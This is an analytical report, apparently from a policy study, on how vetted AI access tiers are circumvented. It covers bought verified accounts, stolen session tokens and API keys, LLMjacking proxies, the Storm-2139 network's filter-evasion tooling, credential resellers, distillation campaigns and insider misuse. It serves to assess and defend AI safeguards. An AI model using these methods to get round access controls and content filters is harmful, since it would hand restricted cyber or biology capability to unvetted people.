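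An impostor can also buy an account that has already passed the check. Resistant AI, a company that researches document fraud, tested this by buying a verified business account, according to FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025). The seller provided the login, access to the linked email address and the supporting documents. The documents were fake and the company they described was not in the relevant business registry, but the account was usable.

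This is the clearest case because the researchers ended up controlling a working account. It was a single purchase, so it shows only that some offers are genuine. Sophisticated forgery may also have been unnecessary, since a search of the business registry should have exposed the company.

Resistant AI also counted advertisements for accounts. It found roughly 3,000 on 100 websites, covering accounts at about 200 companies, and more than 150,000 in one month across 55 Telegram channels. These are a vendor's figures, and sellers can post the same account many times or advertise accounts they don't have. The counts are reasonable evidence that a market exists, but they don't reliably show its size.

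The market also makes retry limits less effective. A specialist can spread the cost of many failed applications across many buyers, and each buyer pays only for a successful one. If an AI company later checked the buyer for repeated failures, it would find none.

### A real name does not prove a real job

Approval for a verified-access tier also depends on the applicant's work and intentions, not just their identity. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026), a proposal for an identity service, treats a government ID, an employer's login and a verified professional profile as separate pieces of evidence, and lets each company decide which combination is enough. This approach makes sense for AI tiers too, because a passport doesn't show whether its holder tests software for a living.

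NIST lists "false claims", in which someone attaches untrue information to a legitimate identity, as a threat separate from forgery. An applicant to Anthropic's Red Team Access could use their own passport and invent the client reference. Anthropic's other evidence requirements make this harder, because a reviewer can check some of that evidence against outside records. But the trials described above tested passports, licences and faces, so they provide no error rate for forged certificates or redacted reports.

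Good intent is even harder to verify, since no document proves it. The contractor in the Mythos case apparently had a real identity and a real job. An identity check can still deter misuse by leaving someone to hold responsible. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests that OpenAI checked developers partly to link real people to harmful requests that slipped past its safeguards. A forged identity removes that benefit, but if a real person served as a front, investigators at least have someone to question.

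It is unclear whether any AI company has disclosed a case of a forged identity in a restricted tier. Forrester's article reports none, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme pages mainly set out rules, so a case could appear in one of their separate reports on misuse. The technical fault in OpenAI's verification process is not evidence of forgery. A lack of disclosures would be only mildly reassuring, because an invented person can't notice the fraud and complain, as the owner of a stolen passport may eventually do.

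## How are vetted accounts and API keys stolen?

A thief who takes over an approved account doesn't have to pass the identity check, because the account's owner already has. Often the thief doesn't have to log in either. Multi-factor login requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone, but only at login. After that, the server accepts the session token alone, so a thief who steals the token can get into the account "without actually logging in", as Okta, a company that sells login systems, puts it. A program that uses an API key never goes through a login.

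Passkeys make passwords much less useful to a thief, but the server still issues a token after a passkey login, and malware on the machine can copy it. Many tokens expire within an hour, but this helps less than it seems to, because the browser also stores a longer-lived "refresh" token that obtains new ones, and malware can copy that too.

A copied credential doesn't always work. The owner may have logged out, or the service may detect that the session has moved to another country, although thieves use special browsers and relay servers to hide the move. An organisation can also restrict its account to requests from its own internet addresses, as OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber. This restriction should stop a thief who copies a key to another machine, but not one who works through the victim's computer.

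The other details that OpenAI's Daybreak requires, such as the model name and the Blue or Red setting, are not secret. A configuration file that contains the key may well contain them too.

### Where thieves find them

Personal computers are a major source of stolen accounts and keys. Infostealers are malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys from the machines it infects. Okta found one on a Windows computer whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV*, and the stolen files included ChatGPT session data. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that a single infostealer, Lumma, infected more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May 2025. Some newer infostealers search specifically for OpenAI and Anthropic keys and for AI tools' settings files.

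Phishing can also yield a session token, even if the victim's computer has no malware. In one common version, a fake login page passes the victim's password and login code to the real site, then keeps the token the site sends back. Microsoft estimates that Tycoon 2FA, a criminal service that got past multi-factor login, had affected 96,000 victims since 2023.

Thieves can also find keys in public code, without breaking into anything. Programmers sometimes write a key into a program to get it working and forget to remove it before publishing. Criminals run tools that search code repositories for such keys, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed against an alleged ring of key thieves.

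Attackers can also get access to AI models by breaking into cloud accounts. Many organisations use models through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so an intruder in such an account can use any model it has access to, and may be able to request access to more. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes the request forms that cloud companies then used as a minor obstacle, because approval was usually quick and sometimes automatic.

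The AI companies' verified-access tiers have much stricter applications but share part of this weakness. An Anthropic administrator can add colleagues without a new application, so a thief who took over the administrator's account might be able to extend the exemption to another user, who could keep it after the stolen session ended. An administrator's login may therefore be more valuable to a thief than an engineer's. This is an inference from the published rules, and no public case seems to show such an attack.

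Finally, some software stores many keys in one place. A tool like LiteLLM, whose compromise led to the Mercor breach, normally needs a key for each AI company it connects to, so an intruder could take every key at once.

### What one free dump contained

The best public count of stolen AI credentials comes from Okta's August 2026 study. Criminals sell infostealer data in bundles called logs, usually by subscription, and give some away to attract customers. On 2 August 2026, a Telegram channel released a free 7-gigabyte batch. It contained 5,871 folders, one for each infected machine, from 162 countries. Okta's researchers searched the folders for AI services' session tokens and API keys, and checked which tokens had passed their expiry date.

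| Service | Session tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Share unexpired | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 |
| Cursor (a coding tool) | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 |

About 7% of the infected machines held an Anthropic token, which is a lot for a single AI company. The Google, Microsoft and Amazon figures are harder to interpret, because one login at each company covers email, shopping or cloud storage as well as AI. Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, but that conclusion depends heavily on counting Google tokens, which were on 71% of the machines.

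OpenAI is missing from this table because it uses a different kind of token. The researchers found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. Encryption doesn't protect the account, because a thief can send the token back to the server without decrypting it. Okta doesn't report separately how many of OpenAI's tokens were unexpired.

The dump also contained 24 API keys that still worked, about one for every 245 machines. They were for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, and none was for Anthropic. There were far fewer keys than tokens, but a key can be more useful to a thief because it typically works until someone deletes it and is easy to use in other software.

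The dump is not a fair sample of infected machines, because the criminals chose what to give away and may have kept or already sold the most valuable logs. Okta also reports expiry dates for the session tokens, not attempts to log in with them. A service can end a session before its token expires, so 164 is the most Anthropic tokens that could have worked on the day of release. The proportion that worked was probably higher than 29% on the day of each theft, and someone who buys fresh logs should expect the same.

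Okta doesn't report that any of the credentials belonged to a verified-access tier, which is roughly what one would expect from a sample this small. If one Anthropic account in a thousand had an exemption, and the owners of those accounts were infected as often as everybody else, the 404 machines would contain 0.4 such accounts on average, and most dumps of this size would contain none. An outbreak as large as Lumma's, with the same 7% share, would reach about 27. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and security professionals are probably more careful than people who download pirated games, though some surely share a computer with less careful relatives. Still, one dump without a known exemption is weak evidence that these accounts are safe.

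Okta also lists three recent thefts of AI usage. One organisation lost nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key, and a software architect received a $25,000 bill. An AI testing organisation might be given early access to a model, as the contractor's employer was in the Mythos case, but Okta doesn't say the $600,000 theft involved a restricted model.

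### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

The most detailed public account of the harmful use of stolen AI keys is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. The keys belonged to customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The account below is largely Microsoft's, since its allegations have apparently not been tested at trial.

Microsoft says it noticed in late July 2024 that people were using customers' API keys to make images its rules prohibit. It investigated and concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The thieves allegedly made thousands of harmful images, among them sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

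Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the tools, including a program that let people request images without knowing how to code. They also wrote a reverse proxy, a server between the users and Microsoft that attached a stolen key to each request and forwarded it. The providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. The creators and providers could profit from the keys whatever users did with them. Microsoft says that three of the seven users it sued don't appear to have made prohibited content.

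The scheme also shows that requiring other technical details with a key does little to protect it. An Azure request needed the key, the name of the customer's installation and the right server address, and the proxy supplied all three.

How the group got the keys is less clear. Microsoft's blog post says they were "scraped from public sources", which suggests keys left in published code. The complaint, filed at about the same time, says that the precise method is unknown and that at least one defendant had a history on a website that trades in stolen data. The complaint is probably more reliable, because lawyers had to vouch for it in court. The keys may also have come from more than one source.

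The stolen keys carried special permission, at least in a weak sense, because Azure OpenAI was a "Limited Access" service and customers had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria to use it. But customers needed further approval to fully control the content filters, and Microsoft never says that any victim had it. Microsoft's description of the software suggests that at least some did not. The program tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting users' prompts into safer ones, and it reported when the filters had rejected a prompt, which helped the group work out what would get through. Someone with a key that switched the filters off would have little need for these features.

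The Storm-2139 case is good evidence that thieves can use a vetted customer's key to reach a restricted service. The group apparently had to defeat the safeguards as well, so the case is not evidence that it stole an exemption from them.

Microsoft invalidated and replaced the stolen keys, and says the group would otherwise have kept using them after September 2024. After Microsoft sued in December, a federal court in Virginia let it seize a website the group relied on, and the members began to blame one another. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes a message to Microsoft's lawyers about a chat server that allegedly sold Azure access for more than $100. The message, which Microsoft reproduced, also mentions a proxy with over 3,500 users. Its writer wanted to shift suspicion to someone else, so neither number is reliable.

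In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case, and said it was preparing referrals to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

There is no sign of a final outcome in the lawsuit. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that tracks the case, lists no coverage after January 2025. As of mid-2026, Microsoft's list of its legal actions mentioned only the seizure of domains in this case. The same list records prison sentences in Egypt for the case against Fake ONNX, a phishing service. Microsoft would probably publicize an arrest or judgment, but there could be a sealed criminal case.

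### LLMjacking, from one intrusion to a marketplace

This kind of theft is called LLMjacking, after "large language model", the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The cloud-security company Sysdig introduced the term in May 2024, basing it on "cryptojacking", in which intruders use other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency.

Brucato reports that in the original case, attackers entered a system through an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and stole cloud credentials from it. They then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models on the victim's Amazon account. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services. It checked whether a model was available, without having it generate text, and whether the victim kept records of prompts. Brucato also found signs of the type of reverse proxy that Storm-2139 used, which suggested that the attackers meant to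 sell access.

Many later articles repeat Brucato's figure of $46,000 a day, but no victim in the report lost that amount. It is a worst case for the Claude 2 model, which cost an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. (A token in this sense is a fragment of text, and has nothing to do with a session token.) Amazon's initial limit was 500,000 of these per minute in each region, and Brucato assumed that a thief would reach the limit in four regions all day:

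500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

In October 2024, Sysdig (2024) reported that one victim owed $30,000 after three hours. Sysdig also estimated that an attack could cost over $100,000 a day if nobody stopped it, although the announcement's heading describes this potential cost as money "lost per day".

By early 2025 there was better evidence of a business in stolen access. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes more than 20 proxies, one of which sold a month's access for $30. According to its own published statistics, that proxy handled roughly 133,000 prompts in about four and a half days using 36 keys, most of them for OpenAI.

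Sysdig values this usage at almost $50,000, while the proxy's own counter showed about $22,000. The counter priced all text at the lower rate, which applies to what users send to a model. Sysdig used the average of that rate and the much higher one for what the model generates, which assumes equal quantities of each. The true figure is probably between the two. It may well be nearer the lower one, because chat programs usually resend the earlier conversation with every message, so the model receives far more text than it generates. By either estimate, customers paid a dollar each for a service that cost someone else thousands of dollars a day.

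*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a later campaign linked to a marketplace that sold access to AI models. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, observed the campaign in December 2025 and January 2026 through honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Bots searched the internet for exposed AI systems, and two to eight hours later, on average, computers linked to the marketplace tested what the bots had found. The marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60% and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

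The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. These were attacks on decoys, so the count doesn't show how many real systems the sellers took over. Not all the sessions came from the marketplace. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate campaign, which looked for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other software.

More importantly, the attackers mostly looked for systems that required no credential, such as a company's own AI server left open to the internet. Such a server often runs a model that anyone can download for free, in which case the attackers steal only computing power. The operation therefore shows that buyers and sellers of hijacked AI access can find each other, but it provides very little evidence of how often thieves steal keys from vetted holders.

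Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, presents the marketplace as fulfilling Sysdig's 2024 prediction that criminals would commercialise the practice. The prediction was a good one, but the marketplace seems to match it partly because the definition has broadened. Brucato used "LLMjacking" to mean the use of stolen cloud credentials, while Morin also includes exposed servers. Morin relies on outside research about the marketplace and adds no new measurements. The trend towards organised selling seems real, since the 2025 proxy and the 2026 marketplace are independent examples, but nobody has published consistent figures over time to show how fast it has grown.

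### Why a vetted credential is worth more to a thief

An ordinary stolen key mainly saves its buyer money. Most buyers could get the same model legally, so they have no reason to pay more than the normal price, which is consistent with the 40–60% discounts. But Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that sellers also served customers who could not simply open an account, because an AI service had banned them or they were in a sanctioned country.

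Without a stolen credential, almost everyone who wants to misuse a verified-access tier would be refused, however much they were willing to pay. A buyer who needs attack techniques that OpenAI's general model almost always refuses to provide would pay for the credential's permissions rather than its computing time.

Thieves already sort stolen credentials by what each one permits. The scripts that Sysdig collected in early 2025 checked an OpenAI key's subscription level and which models it could use. For Azure keys, they also checked the status of the content filters. Sysdig doesn't mention a script that checks for access to Daybreak or Anthropic's tiers, which didn't exist at the time, but such a check would presumably be easy to add.

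No one seems to have published a price for a stolen credential with a cyber exemption, so we can only guess how much more it sells for than an ordinary one. The premium is limited because some buyers could get adequate help from a downloadable model or by tricking a public one, and because the owner might cancel the credential within the hour.

Stolen access also hides the thief, because the AI company's records link each request to an account, and the thief's requests initially look like the holder's. In the Azure case, Microsoft first saw that its customers' keys were being used to make prohibited images, and learned only by investigating that the customers were not responsible. The images at least alerted Microsoft to the misuse. A thief using a penetration-testing firm's account could ask for a working exploit without standing out, because the AI company expects such requests from that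 firm. It would probably refuse the same request from an ordinary account.

Some holders also leave fewer records. Microsoft stored Azure prompts for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but let certain customers with sensitive data apply to opt out. Anthropic likewise exempts some organisations from its data-retention rule. These exemptions exist for good reasons, such as legal limits on sharing data, but if someone stole a credential from one of these organisations, it would be much harder to reconstruct what the thief had asked for.

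The bill is also unlikely to reveal the theft. Most of the losses described above stood out because thieves resold access in bulk or used as much as they could. A thief who wants a single exploit may need less computing than the real engineer uses in a morning. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent thieves who use a lot of computing, and the lack of a published theft from a cyber tier is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

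Under OpenAI's terms, the holder is responsible for whatever the thief does with the account or key. Until someone proves the theft, an honest firm may also be suspected of selling its key, because a firm that had sold one would at first say it was stolen too.

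## How is access shared, pooled and resold?

A vetted account holder can also willingly share access with others. An engineer might lend a login to a colleague who is still awaiting approval, a team might keep one API key in a shared file, or a consultant might run a client's questions through the firm's account. In each case, the AI company sees only the vetted account holder's credential.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often users share logins within a verified-access tier. A general survey of password sharing at work would be a poor substitute, because an employee who shares a stock-photo site login may be far more careful when sharing a login could make the firm lose access to GPT-6 Cyber.

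When someone lends a login to a colleague on the approved team, the main problem is that the AI company can no longer tell who made each request. The colleague may well be entitled to the exemption. Running a client's requests through the account is more serious, because it gives the exemption to someone nobody has checked. Anthropic's seat limits could encourage sharing. A testing firm with 100 staff and 75 seats has a reason to let people take turns on a login, although no public case shows a firm doing so.

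The evidence of sharing is better for ordinary subscriptions. A flat monthly plan costs much less than the same amount of use through an API, so splitting one saves money. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes sellers who divide a $200 Claude plan among several customers and give each an hourly quota. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that Chinese AI developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams.

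### How a reseller hides its customers

A reseller turns sharing into a business by putting many accounts behind one internet address. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how this works at services that Chinese developers call transfer stations. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and signing up requires a foreign phone number and credit card. The customer instead pays the reseller in yuan and sends requests to the reseller's server. Like Storm-2139's proxy, the server forwards each request to Anthropic through an account from its pool. Anthropic sees the account and the server's address but not who the customer is, and even the reseller may know little about the customer.

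If Anthropic bans one account, the server uses another. Few resellers create all these accounts themselves. Qian describes a chain of specialists, including merchants who register accounts in bulk, services that supply phone numbers, and engineers who study changes in Anthropic's detection. Stolen keys and credit cards add to the supply.

Some suppliers also use recruits as fronts to pass identity checks. According to Qian's informal conversations and desk research, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit residents to pass the checks in person. No one has measured how many of these recruits there are. A recruit's face and passport might be enough to keep an ordinary account open, but they wouldn't be enough for Anthropic's Red Team Access, which requires testers' certificates and a client reference.

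Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that shows how little an account can reveal about its users. Someone spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller, who had opened it shortly beforehand with a randomly generated email address and used it to relay messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

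Anthropic concludes from this and its other biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through programmes for trusted users. Those programmes work only if the trusted user is also the person asking. If a vetted account holder ran a relay like this one, requests from a dozen unvetted customers would look to Anthropic like heavy use by one approved researcher.

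### Prices, users and the size of the market

Resellers charge very little. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude that charged customers 5–15% of the official price per token. It said its prices were low because it bought cloud accounts that came with free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers, and pooled them.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports "nearly 900 active users", a figure taken from a status page that a configuration mistake exposed. The page listed 881 total users and 872 active ones. "Active" may only mean that the operators hadn't closed the account, since it would be odd for 99% of a service's customers to be using it. But the operators apparently didn't intend to publish the figure, which makes it more credible than an advertisement.

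Ecomagent, another service that Okta examined, had fewer than 1,000 users and attributed its prices to credits for start-ups. Anthropic offers start-ups $25,000 to $100,000 in credits, and Google offers up to $350,000.

Kirk puts typical discounts at 70–90%. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, compared 49 Chinese relays and found median discounts of 94–98% at the ten cheapest. Lenhard's main example is a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. The article describes this as $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, but 425 divided by 3,333 gives a price of 0.13 *yuan* per dollar of credit. That is about two cents at seven yuan to the dollar, which agrees with Lenhard's other figures.

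Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised Lenhard's findings, notes that most resellers use open-source programs that also have legitimate uses, such as spreading a company's requests across several keys. Finding this software on a customer's server is therefore not enough to conclude that the customer is a reseller.

Free credits explain part of the discount, but some resellers may also make money by selling records of their customers' conversations. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from these sales, though Qian considered the claim unverified. Anthropic has since reported that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors.

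The size of the whole market is much harder to establish. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) has 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. The two figures may count different things, and one reseller can run many servers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites a single occupant of a Beijing office building for the claim that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to American models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) repeats the claim about the six tenants as fact.

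### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

The largest published counts come from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

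One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. It is unclear whether these accounts are among the 24,000.

Qian argues that such networks are a public market that serves professors, students and hobbyists as well as AI laboratories, and objects that Anthropic and a White House memo that followed in April treat them as tools of a few laboratories. This is probably right, and the mixed traffic that Anthropic describes supports it. Some of the fraudulent accounts may well have served ordinary programmers too.

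When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This speed is unsurprising for a public model, because every account in the pool can use it as soon as it is released. A restricted model would not spread through a pool this way, because ordinary accounts would lack permission to use it.

The counts grew considerably during 2026. The first three rows below come from the February report and the others from the September one.

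| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Up to February 2026 | No separate figure |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Up to February 2026 | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Up to February 2026 | No separate figure |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July 2026 | 5,380 in one network |
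| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | No figure |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 |

Some of this growth may reflect better detection. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September count is 122 million higher. Even at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the additional exchanges would take more than 40 days, so they can't all have happened in July. The June count must have stopped well before the end of the month or missed a lot of traffic.

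Some accounts were also much easier to spot than others. At its peak, Alibaba's traffic averaged roughly 850 exchanges per account per day. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it used all of them equally, each made fewer than six requests a day. No single account would look unusual at that rate, so Anthropic would have to notice what the accounts had in common.

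According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using its own Kimi model, and DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers. People could therefore send requests to Claude through a chain of other companies without knowing it. One such user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person.

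Anthropic competes with these developers and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it says its findings strengthen the case for them. These interests could bias its interpretation, but its counts are more reliable because it can see the accounts and requests directly. Its weakest inference concerns MiniMax, which it says used a shell company to set up a reselling service. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax built it to collect training data. But any reseller in China might offer only those models, because its customers can get Chinese ones without a reseller.

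### Measures since the autumn

When Anthropic banned the accounts in Alibaba's first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to its second. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that competitors were buying from the same suppliers.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It may also require an identity check if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. The new check could catch a reseller who passed an earlier one with a borrowed identity, but someone recruited to pass checks on a reseller's behalf could presumably pass again if they were still willing to help.

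Other changes make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing all of it, and since Fable 5.1 Anthropic has stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the reasoning. These changes may reduce demand from rival developers, but they don't deter a customer who just wants one answer.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that AI companies look for unusual accounts and prompts, share what they find with one another and with cloud companies, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers and might never learn why.

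### Buyers often get a different model

Academics also commonly use resold access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched academic research for shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to a company's model without documenting how they obtain it. They started with papers with public code from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. A wider search for these and similar services found 17 shadow APIs in 187 papers.

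The 21 out of 92 (23%) is the better guide to how common the practice was, at least among researchers who published code. The 187 papers came from a search for known shadow APIs, so they can't be used to estimate what share of researchers used one. Most of the papers had passed peer review. Individuals who didn't disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote.

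The researchers then tested the same eight models on each of three popular services, making 24 combinations of model and service, or "endpoints". They used a fingerprint test, which asks a model a set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right model, but not closely.

The test seems accurate enough to support the general finding. On servers whose real models the researchers knew, it wrongly failed correctly labeled ones 3% of the time. At that rate, the expected number of false failures among the 24 endpoints is less than one.

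But not all eleven failures were downgrades. Six endpoints matched a cheaper or weaker model, such as a small open model sold as GPT-5, and one apparently matched an older version of the model advertised. The other four matched a larger or newer model from the same developer. Two of these apparently served Gemini 2.5 Flash under the name of the older 2.0 version, and the test was 96% accurate on that pair when the researchers knew which model they were testing.

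Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the three services the researchers audited. The model passed the fingerprint test on all three. Zhang and colleagues say that a drop in performance does not show what caused it, so the services may have degraded the answers in some way other than swapping the model. Qian presents the drop as evidence of swapping and incorrectly says that the researchers audited all 17 services.

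The results for three services show that a buyer can't assume a service provides the model named on its price list. They don't establish a fraud rate for the other 14 services or for the whole market.

### Authorised resale through clouds and aggregators

Some resale is lawful. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other companies' models on their clouds, and aggregators such as OpenRouter give developers one connection to many models. Zhang and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of a shadow API because registered companies run them and document where the requests go.

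A documented route can still hide the end user. The US agencies say that Chinese developers' routes for distillation included cloud providers and aggregators, and that some aggregators automatically obscure information about users. There may be a legitimate reason for this, since a business customer may want its users' details kept private, but the AI company loses the same information as it would with an illicit reseller.

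An AI company's identity check may not always apply to customers who use its model through a cloud company. The cloud company may run its own check, as Microsoft did with its eligibility rules for Azure OpenAI, or it may rely on the AI company's approval. For Anthropic's public models, the Poison Claude case suggests that checks on at least one cloud were weak. The service said it could reach several versions of Claude Opus through Amazon accounts it had bought for their free credits. If that is true, any identity check Anthropic applied to its own customers did not prevent it.

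OpenAI and Anthropic allow some security vendors to serve customers with the restricted cyber models, and those vendors are responsible for their own end users. End users therefore go through an identity check only if the vendor runs one.

### Has anyone resold a restricted tier?

Almost all of the evidence above is about people who wanted an ordinary model at a lower price or in a country where its developer doesn't sell it. None of it documents the sale of a cyber or biology exemption. The models Okta found on sale at Poison Claude and Ecomagent were all publicly available.

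Anthropic's February report lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. This shows that fraudsters had already learned to pose as security researchers. But Anthropic gives no separate figure for the security research programmes and doesn't say whether their members received free credit, relaxed refusals or both. It says only that it has strengthened verification for these programmes.

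In September, Anthropic reported that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It also found no malicious cyber activity on any Fable or Mythos model in the cases it investigated. This evidence is useful, but it covers only distillation and misuse that Anthropic detected, so it could miss some sales of access. For example, Anthropic might not detect a buyer who asked for a few exploits through a testing firm's account.

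The report also covers cases only up to August 2026, before Anthropic opened Mythos to individual applicants in October. It sorts cases by model, so a resold exemption that relaxes the refusals on a public model, as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue does, would not stand out.

TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that a group linked to China may have accessed Mythos. The claim is about access, not a sale, and the group could have obtained that access in several ways.

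Zhipu's behaviour suggests that some buyers have easier options than a vetted account. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to distil the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but the safeguards made the results worse. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, explicitly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. As far as Anthropic could see, Zhipu did not seek a vetted account, even though it is a large AI developer and specifically wanted cyber capabilities.

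The reseller's business model also fits restricted tiers poorly. A transfer station depends on treating accounts as disposable, but replacing a vetted account requires an application and evidence of real work. Anyone who sold access to a vetted account would probably charge a high price to a few customers, and would have little reason to advertise on a public website. A lack of public advertisements is therefore only weak evidence that no such sales take place.

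An advertisement for Claude Mythos 5.2 would be weak evidence that a reseller has access to it, because resellers often substitute one model for another. Fingerprinting might not detect a swap with Claude Fable 5.2, because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A customer who paid for Mythos and received Fable might not notice until the model refused a request.

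## What happens when someone inside a vetted organisation misuses its access?

An employee can misuse a verified-access tier without lending or selling a login. An authorised tester might ask the model for an exploit to sell or to use against a former employer. The request would come from the right account, project and internet address. Preventing this depends mainly on whom the organisation hires and how closely it supervises them, both of which the AI company has left to the organisation.

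### Who chooses the people

Each step below the approved organisation takes the choice of user further from the AI company.

| Who or what gets access | Who grants it | What someone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The AI company | Its business, its planned use and the identity of the employee who signs the application |
| Administrator | The organisation | Whatever the organisation normally checks when it hires or promotes |
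| Employee | An administrator | The employer's hiring checks; for Anthropic's two higher tiers, the organisation attests that it runs background checks |
| Contractor | The organisation | Possibly only what the contractor's own firm checked |
| Automated agent | The employee who sets it up | The software's key or token, which doesn't identify a person |

OpenAI's cyber terms let customers give access to "personnel" but don't define the word, so whether a freelance tester counts may depend on the customer's main contract. The terms also refer to "specific end user IDs" that OpenAI has approved, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes knows which accounts have the exemption, though that doesn't tell it whether the people using them are honest.

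The terms for OpenAI's government tier are clearer about contractors. Defence companies, integrators and security vendors may use the tier only to support the approved government work, not for their own corporate security. The same request from an engineer at a defence company could therefore be permitted for one job and forbidden for another, and only someone who knew which job it was for could tell.

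Contractors are often the hardest people for an organisation to supervise. Summer Fowler, an adviser quoted by IANS, warns that security is "only as strong as the least-governed partner in the chain". IANS recommends that companies review contractors' access, and remove it when the contractors leave, as carefully as they would for their own most sensitive systems.

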